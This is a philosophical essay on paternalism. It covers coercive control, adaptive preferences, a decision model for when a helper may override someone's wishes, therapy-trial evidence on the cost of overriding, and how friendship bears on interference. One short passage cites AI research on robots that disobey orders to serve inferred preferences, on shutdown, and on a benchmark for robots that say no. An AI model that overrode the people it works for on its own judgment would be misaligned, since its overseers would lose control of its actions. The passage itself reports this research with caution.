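Coercive control is a continuing pattern in which one person dominates another, for instance by isolating, watching and threatening her and controlling the money. Closed religious or political groups can treat members in similar ways. Tiberius thinks that helping someone who has been in a cult long enough to value it genuinely may mean overriding that value, because the cult endangers her health and even her life. This reasoning rests on the danger, so it doesn't justify relatives acting against a group that is merely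 odd.

Restrictions are poor evidence by themselves. A nun may have given up money, marriage and most visits home, and a controlled wife may have lost the same things. The difference lies mainly in what happens to someone who hesitates. A novice in a decent convent can tell her superiors that she has doubts, take a year to think, and leave without anyone threatening her. A helper who suspects pressure can look for signs like these:

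- The person says one thing in company and another when alone, or asks the helper to keep an answer secret.
- Questions and refusals bring punishment, such as rages, threats or the loss of money.
- The partner or group controls what she would need in order to leave, such as her passport, her bank account or her contact with outsiders.
- Several attachments of many years have lapsed in a few months, and each loss suits the partner or the group.

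No single sign is conclusive, since couples quarrel about money and new parents neglect their friends without any pressure being involved. Several signs together are good grounds for thinking that the person professes her values because she has to. Strong conviction is not a sign of pressure, and neither is her relatives' dislike of what she believes. A convert who stops answering her mother's calls, for example, may just be tired of hearing her mother mock her faith.

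Suppose Liam tells a friend that he wants a lasting marriage and that he no longer cares about his old friends. She should treat the two statements differently. Liam talked about growing old with someone long before he met his fiancé, so that value did not come from the fiancé. His indifference to his old friends is recent, and if the fiancé sulks for days after every dinner with them and reads Liam's messages, she has good reason to doubt it. The control defeats the presumption in favour of that statement, but she still does not know what Liam would say if he were free of it.

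To find that out, his friend can make sure Liam knows he has somewhere else to live. Baber says Vasanti stayed because she did not know that anyone would take her in. If Liam's flat is in his fiancé's name, his friend can tell him privately that he can have her spare room whenever he wants, whether or not he gets married. She should not make him promise to break off the engagement first, because then she and his fiancé would both be bargaining with him over where he lives. If he has somewhere to go and time away from his fiancé, and still chooses to marry him, she has much better evidence that he means it.

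Whether an attachment lasts after time away from the pressure matters more than how it began. After the Stockholm robbery, the hostage who had begged to leave with the robbers met one of them several times, and their families became friends. Although the friendship started in captivity, she kept it up when she was free to end it, which makes it much stronger evidence of what she valued than her plea from the vault, which was weak evidence.

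Liam could also have lowered his expectations without anyone controlling him. After years of his mother's disapproval, he might have concluded that an unappreciative man is the most he can hope for. A spare room would do little about that, but an evening with two men who have been kind to each other for thirty years might help more.

### Whose contentment outsiders doubt

Outsiders apply these doubts unevenly. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power*, argues that Western feminists easily confuse the unfamiliar with the unacceptable when they judge women elsewhere. She cites Joan Scott's analysis of the French campaign against Muslim headscarves in schools. Many French people thought it tragic that girls were covering the beauty of their faces, and assumed that a free woman displays herself in public. Scott thinks both codes of behaviour are patriarchal,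 but the French could see this only in the Muslim one. Khader also describes an American audience for a paper by Sondra Hale on Sudan. Hale presented figures showing that Sudanese women in the 1960s had better employment and political representation than women elsewhere, but the audience stayed fixed on genital cutting.

Disabled people, whose testimony Yancey defends, face the same treatment. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses the worry that dismissing people's strongly held preferences as adaptive calls their rationality into question.

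Nussbaum replies that recognising adaptive preferences is not colonial, since Nehru used the idea against the British. But Nehru was describing himself and his own people. An outsider who makes the same judgement about them has less evidence and may have an interest in believing it.

Some evidence suggests that the public is slower than theorists fear to dismiss a person's values as the product of deprivation or pressure. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of what people think about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that they often saw her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she is. Changing the cultural setting of the story made no difference. However, the survey used only one imagined case, and some respondents tended to blame the woman, which is also a failure to listen to her.

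The idea that people adapt their values to deprivation is most dangerous when contentment itself is treated as evidence of it. A poor woman who complains is then deprived, and one who doesn't complain has adapted, so nothing she could say would count in her favour. A helper should decide in advance what answer would convince her that the woman means what she says. She should also look for evidence about this particular woman, such as a threat or an option she has never heard of, rather than rely on what people say about women like her. And she can test her judgement by applying it to someone of her own class. If she thinks a surgeon who gives up her weekends and friendships for her work is dedicated, she needs a reason for thinking that a cleaner who does the same for her church is brainwashed.

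## How strong the presumption should be

When a helper finds that someone is under pressure, mistaken or ill, she has a reason to doubt what he says he wants. She still has to decide how much doubt is enough to act against his word, which depends on how reliable each of them is and how bad each possible mistake would be. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how these considerations combine, but it cannot be used to decide a real case.

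### A simple model

A person and a helper disagree about which of two options is better for the person by his own standards. Before either gives an opinion, each option is equally likely to be the better one. The person judges such matters correctly with probability s and the helper with probability h, and their mistakes are independent.

The person is right and the helper wrong in s(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in h(1 − s) of them. Given that they disagree, the chance that the person is right is therefore

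p = s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

The helper also needs to know what is at stake. If she overrides him and he was right, the mistake costs him L1. If she defers and he was wrong, it costs him L2. Overriding him has a further cost, r, whoever is right, because people resent it and trust the helper less afterwards. On average, then, overriding costs pL1 + r and deferring costs (1 − p)L2. Overriding is better only if

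p < (L2 − r) / (L1 + L2)

Suppose Liam is right about such things 85 per cent of the time and his friend 70 per cent. Suppose also that either mistake causes a loss of 10 and that overriding him adds a loss of 2. When they disagree, the chance that he is right is 0.71. She should override him only if that chance is below 0.40, so she should defer. The table varies one value at a time, keeping L1 at 10 and r at 2.

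| Situation | Chance that the person is right | Override only below | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.71 | 0.40 | Defer |
| A false belief cuts s to 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 | Override, narrowly |
| The helper thinks h is 0.90, but it is 0.70 | 0.71 (she calculates 0.39) | 0.40 | Defer, though she will override |
| Wrongly deferring costs 30 | 0.71 | 0.70 | Nearly even |

If overriding did no harm in itself and both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.50. The helper should then override whenever she was the better judge, so there would be no presumption. With r at 2, she has to be right almost 90 per cent of the time before she should override someone who is right 85 per cent of the time. The gap between those figures is one measure of the presumption's strength.

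In the model, overriding someone with a false belief is only slightly better than deferring to him. The advantage disappears if the helper is right 69 per cent of the time instead of 70, or if the penalty for overriding is 2.2 instead of 2. She can also usually tell him what he has got wrong. Once he knows, s goes back to 0.85, and if he still disagrees with her, he is probably right. Overriding a false belief is therefore better mainly when there is no time to correct it, as at Mill's bridge, or when the person cannot take in the correction.

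Friends' mistakes are seldom unrelated, though the calculation assumes they are. If Liam's friend learned most of what she knows about his fiancé from Liam, she will share many of his errors. They won't argue about those, so a larger share of their disagreements will come from her own errors. If both are right at once 65 per cent of the time, instead of the roughly 60 per cent that unrelated mistakes would give, p rises from 0.71 to 0.80.

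The assumption that the options start out equally likely matters even more. Suppose that nine people in ten would be better off with the option the helper favours. Then p falls to 0.21, and the calculation favours overriding. This reasoning would lead her to override nearly everyone with unusual values, including those who had judged their own case correctly. But people who make unusual choices have often had to think harder about them and explain themselves, so they may be more reliable than usual. If this person is right 95 per cent of the time, p rises to 0.48, and she should defer. Before a helper relies on what most people want, she should find out whether the person knows he is unusual and why he wants something else.

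### Stakes and second chances

The philosopher George Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* (2018), notes that most discussions of when paternalism is justified concentrate on how the harm the person faces if nobody interferes compares with the harm if somebody does, and on how impaired his judgement is. In the model, these are the costs and s. Neither concerns the helper's accuracy, h, although raising h from 0.70 to 0.80 in the starting case lowers the chance that Liam is right from 0.71 to 0.59.

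How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A helper who stops a man at a sound bridge delays him by a minute, but if she lets him cross a rotten one he may die. With L1 at 1, L2 at 1,000 and r at 2, the threshold is 0.997, so she should hold him back even if he is 99 per cent likely to be right about the bridge.

For the same reason, a postponement is easier to justify than a veto. Suppose Liam is about to pay a deposit that he can't get back, and his sister can hold up the payment for a week. The delay leaves him only 1 worse off if he was right, and 10 better off if he was wrong and a week is long enough for him to find out. The threshold rises to 0.73, just above the 0.71 chance that he is right, so she may delay the payment but should not cancel it. The delay is justified only if she leaves the decision to him at the end of the week.

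Sometimes both mistakes are irreversible. If Jackson had wrongly authorised the amputation, Mr B would have lost his foot and his home for good, and a wrong refusal would have shortened his life by perhaps three years. When L1 and L2 are both very large, r has little effect and the threshold is close to 0.50, but r has a much larger effect when both are small. If choosing the wrong tie is a loss of 2.5 for Liam either way, the threshold is 0.10, and a friend who overrules him has to be almost certain that Liam is wrong.

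That comparison assumes that overriding someone is equally bad whatever the subject, which is hard to believe. Liam would forgive a friend who hid his tie much sooner than one who hid a letter from his fiancé. If r grows in proportion to the stakes, the threshold stays at 0.40 however high the stakes are. Physical danger seems different, since a walker pulled back from a collapsing bridge is usually grateful. So the size of the stakes alone is a poor guide. A decision can be important because it is dangerous, which weakens the presumption, or because it expresses what the person cares about, which makes interference worse.

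### When the helper overrates herself

A friend who thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time calculates 0.39, the same figure she would get if Liam really had a false belief, so she cannot tell from the calculation which situation she is in. If Liam's judgement really is poor, the average loss is 5.9 from overriding him and 6.1 from deferring, so overriding is only slightly better. If she has overrated herself, the average loss is 9.1 from overriding and 2.9 from deferring.

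With these numbers, a helper who isn't sure how good she is should hold back. If she thinks she is equally likely to be a 70 per cent judge and a 90 per cent judge, she should treat herself as an 80 per cent judge. The chance that Liam is right is then 0.59, well above the threshold. An accuracy of 0.90 would also be a lot to claim, since relatives correctly predict patients' treatment choices only about two-thirds of the time.

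She would also be wrong to rate Liam a poor judge because he disagrees with her about the wedding. The formula already starts from that disagreement, so she would be counting it twice. She has to estimate his reliability from other evidence, such as how his earlier decisions turned out by his own standards.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is an early formal treatment of a similar problem in machines. It considers a robot that takes orders from a person who is not perfectly rational, so the orders do not always match the person's preferences. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that infers those preferences from the orders and acts on them can always do better for the person than one that follows every order literally.

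The proof does not justify confident disobedience, because the benefit depends on the robot having a good model of what the person cares about. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a robot whose model leaves out something that matters to the person obeys less than it should. If the model includes extra, irrelevant things, the robot obeys more, and still does better than a blindly obedient one. The paper therefore recommends erring towards a more complex model. It also finds that a robot that estimates preferences by a standard statistical method should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If the robot is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

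People can misjudge someone's choices because they misunderstand what that person values. A friend who judges a good life by money and security, and leaves out loyalty, will find it absurd that Liam turned down a better-paid job to stay near his pupils. She will often disagree with him and think him unreliable, when her picture of him is wrong. If she disagrees with someone's choices almost from the day they meet, she should first suspect that she doesn't yet know what he cares about.

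Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied shutting machines down in *The Off-Switch Game* and concluded that machines are safer if they are suitably uncertain about their own objectives. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which cites Milli and colleagues, presents a benchmark for robots that disobey.

### The cost of overriding people

Psychotherapy offers some evidence about r, because researchers can compare clients who get the treatment they prefer with clients who don't. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) combined 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who did not get what they preferred had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out, and their outcomes were slightly worse, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. The effect did not depend on age, gender, ethnicity or education, but it did vary with diagnosis and study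 design.

A stricter analysis found smaller effects. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. It excluded from its calculations any trials in which patients who refused random assignment got the treatment they chose, because those patients differ from the others from the start. Patients who chose their treatment, or happened to get the one they preferred, recovered slightly better from depression (0.17 of a standard deviation). Patients who did neither had 1.46 times the odds of dropping out (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.83). Only six of the 30 studies were of high quality.

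The best way to test whether choosing a treatment helps is to randomly decide who gets to choose, then randomly assign treatments to everyone else. Of the seven depression studies that did this, three found a benefit and four found none. All three anxiety studies with this design found none. Johnson and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis found fewer dropouts but no improvement in depression or anxiety. So the evidence that people stay longer in a treatment they want is stronger than the evidence that they get better.

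Even a clear effect would not measure r. *Activity Preferences and Outcomes* sets out the hypothesis that matching helps because clients have a fairly good sense of what works for them. If so, clients who don't get their preferred treatment do worse because they got a worse treatment, which belongs under L1. But some of the effect may come from disappointment at not getting their choice, which researchers call resentful demoralisation. Johnson and colleagues treat it as a source of bias, since they want to know whether choosing a treatment helps. A helper considering overriding someone should count this disappointment, because it is part of the harm she would cause.

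These trials probably understate the harm done when one friend overrides another. The patients had agreed to take part, and most of those who didn't get the treatment they preferred were assigned by chance, not because anyone thought their judgement was bad. People with strong preferences also tend to stay out of such trials. In one trial with children and adolescents who showed early signs of anorexia, so many carers wanted family-based treatment that the rate of refusing random assignment reached 75 per cent. And a patient whose therapy goes badly can find another therapist, but Liam can't replace a friend of twenty years.

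The dropouts also bear on the model's assumption that a helper who overrides someone succeeds. A client who leaves therapy gets neither the treatment he wanted nor the one his therapist preferred. Suppose an overridden person sometimes goes back to his own choice. In the case of the false belief, overriding gains him about 2.2 on average, from which the helper subtracts 2 for overriding him. If he goes back more than about 8 per cent of the time, the average gain falls below 2, and she should defer. The chance of his going back may decide whether she should defer when her plan needs him to cooperate for months, as a diet or a course of treatment does.

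### Whether closeness weakens the presumption

A close friend probably knows more than a stranger about what Liam cares about, which raises h, and he would feel a betrayal by her more keenly, which raises r. Some philosophers think that closeness also makes overriding someone less wrong in itself. Munch and Midtgaard (2026) isolate this intuition with two cases in *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*. In one, Marc watches a stranger drinking heavily in a park and, when the stranger drops a bottle opener, quietly moves it out of sight for the stranger's own good. In the other, Marc hides the bottle opener from his partner, Sarah, who drinks too much. The interference and the benefit are the same in both cases, yet hiding the opener from Sarah seems less troubling.

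Tsai explains this by the nature of close relationships. He thinks objectionable paternalism either conveys distrust of someone's competence or takes over a decision that belongs to that person. Friends let each other see weaknesses that they hide from everyone else, so a friend who acts on what she has seen is less insulting. A question about your health that may seem intrusive from an acquaintance is kind from a friend. Tsai denies that friends' better knowledge is the whole explanation, since a stranger could in principle have the same information. He also denies that friends have consented to interference, since many friendships just grow, as when two colleagues keep taking the same bus home.

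Tsai's examples include a wife who swaps the cardigan in her husband's suitcase for a blazer before his job interview, and someone who doesn't tell her roommate that an abusive former boyfriend came to the door. The wife's interference may be forgivable because it is trivial and easy to undo. Keeping quiet about the boyfriend may be defensible because the roommate is in danger, and that danger might also excuse a neighbour who did the same.

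Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships* (2023), reject Tsai's explanation. They imagine a woman who keeps falling for men who break her heart and often talks to a friend about it. The friend sees a message to her from another such man and intercepts it. The woman could be grateful for all the listening and still be furious, because it is her love life. Her trust in her friend included trusting that the friend wouldn't do this sort of thing. They also compare a partner who signs you up for a gym for your own good with a doctor who does the same, and the partner seems more insulting.

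They also doubt that intimates have as great an advantage in knowledge as people assume. Therapists and lawyers may know more than a friend about the matter at hand. A friend may need stronger evidence before she interferes, because she is risking a relationship between equals. They cite experiments in which people choosing for someone else were less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. So some distance may improve a helper's judgement.

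They argue that people have this intuition because they tacitly assume consent. If the woman had once said that she wished her friend would stop her before she got in too deep, intercepting the message would be much easier to justify, but because of her consent rather than the friendship. They add that some interference between partners isn't paternalistic. For example, a father who keeps his partner away from drinking companions because he is tired of doing all the childcare is protecting himself.

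Baumann and Betzler (2025), in *Paternalism in Friendship*, take a position between the two. They hold that in clear cases, reasons unrelated to the relationship determine whether paternalism is permissible, and friendship only makes it better or worse. In borderline cases, they think friendship can tip the balance for or against. The model gives the same result if friendship changes r. In the starting case, the friend should defer even if overriding Liam does no harm. In the nearly even case, where the harm of wrongly deferring is 30, she should override him if r is 1 and defer if it is 3.

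Baumann and Betzler also single out continuing patterns of paternalism in friendship as a problem. The model cannot capture them because it considers one decision at a time. A friend could be right about each of twenty interventions and still leave Liam in the habit of waiting for her judgment. Tsai sees a similar danger and thinks a single intervention is easier to justify when the two people help each other over the course of the relationship.

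Midtgaard later moved some way towards Tsai. He and Munch accept that an intimate relationship doesn't always make paternalism less objectionable, but think it can. They explain how with Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, which people undertake together as a body. If Margaret and Michael agree to go for a walk together and she races ahead, he can demand that she wait. A stranger who saw him fall behind would have to ask before helping. Marc and Sarah are likewise jointly committed to their relationship. If her drinking threatens it and he hides the opener, he acts on a commitment that expresses her will as well as his own, so she has less ground to complain that he violated her autonomy. His case would be weaker if her drinking were only a nuisance, and he would have no case for keeping her from a few minutes of TikTok a day.

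A commitment can also strengthen the complaint. Munch and Midtgaard imagine partners, Lou and Matthew, who have agreed never to interfere with each other's goals, even for the other's good. If Lou starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is damaged, Matthew has a reason not to stop her that a passer-by would not have. Munch and Midtgaard leave open whether he should stop her anyway.

This account explains more than Tsai's, but it supports less interference than it seems to. Michael can demand that Margaret wait, and she can answer him, whereas Sarah can't answer Marc because she doesn't know what he has done. She committed herself to a shared life, but she did not obviously agree that he could pursue it behind her back. The account also requires Marc to be right about what the two of them are committed to, as Munch and Midtgaard acknowledge. In one of their examples, he suggests that Sarah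 wear something less revealing to a nightclub, and they think she could fairly object that he has overstepped. But Marc interprets the commitment himself, so he can overestimate his accuracy about that too.

In *Treating like a child*, Mark Schroeder (2020) claims that wrongful paternalism is treating someone as if you were their parent when you are not. Parents may do more because they and their children are committed to a future in which each shapes who the other becomes, and he allows that other relationships can be like this to some degree. That may be why couples who have been together for decades take liberties that would be outrageous in a new partner. But it is risky for a helper to justify her own interference this way, since later approval from someone whose values she has shaped proves little about whether she was right to interfere.

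Being close to someone does permit more, short of overriding their choices. *“I Thought We Were Friends!”* (2025) observes that most people would let friends give advice and tell hard truths that would be unwelcome from an acquaintance. Officials have the least latitude. Bengtson and Midtgaard report Enoch's view that the state should treat people's choices as politically conclusive evidence of their deep commitments, partly because looking further is none of its business. In the model's terms, an official should act as though p were 1. Liam's friend may look further and tell him what she finds. If she wants permission to do more, she can ask him for it while nothing is at stake.

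### When a refusal ends the calculation

In the model, the wrong of overriding someone is a loss, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation he will die without, and his doctor sets the loss from wrongly deferring to him at 1,000. If L1 stays at 10 and r at 2, the threshold is 0.99. The model then implies that she should operate against his will even if he is 95 per cent likely to be right about what is best for him by his own standards. Hardly anyone who works in medicine would accept this.

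She could raise r. But to protect every competent patient who refuses, she would have to set it higher than any possible benefit, and then nobody would be justified in stopping the man at the bridge. The objection is that a competent person's refusal does not belong in this sum at all. If his will is structurally decisive, as Groll holds, the doctor should not weigh it against the good that the operation would do him.

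The point is clearer when less is at stake than life and death. Bengtson and Midtgaard recount an example of Enoch's in which he asks his daughter to pass the salt and she refuses for the sake of his health. He tells her that he knows the risks and that it is his body and his life. She could weigh his annoyance against the benefit to his heart and still keep the salt. Like Bob, he would object to the weighing itself, however much weight she gave his annoyance.

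Philosophers who reject the objection have to explain this complaint in some other way. Van Oosterum distinguishes two versions of the idea that a person's will excludes appeals to his good: that his good cannot justify overriding him, and that it must not be the helper's motive. He finds problems with both and would instead weigh the person's will against other reasons. That view easily accounts for the bridge case, but it gives a patient a right to refuse only when the benefit of ignoring him is not too great, and that benefit is greatest when he is refusing something that would save his life.

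A helper who accepts the objection can still use the sum before the person has decided, for instance to choose which doubts to raise with Liam. A surrogate can use it when the person is unable to decide, as Carl was. But if Liam's friend has told him everything she knows about his fiancé, and he has thought it over free of pressure and asked her to stay out of it, the decision is his, even if she thinks there is only a one in five chance that he is right.
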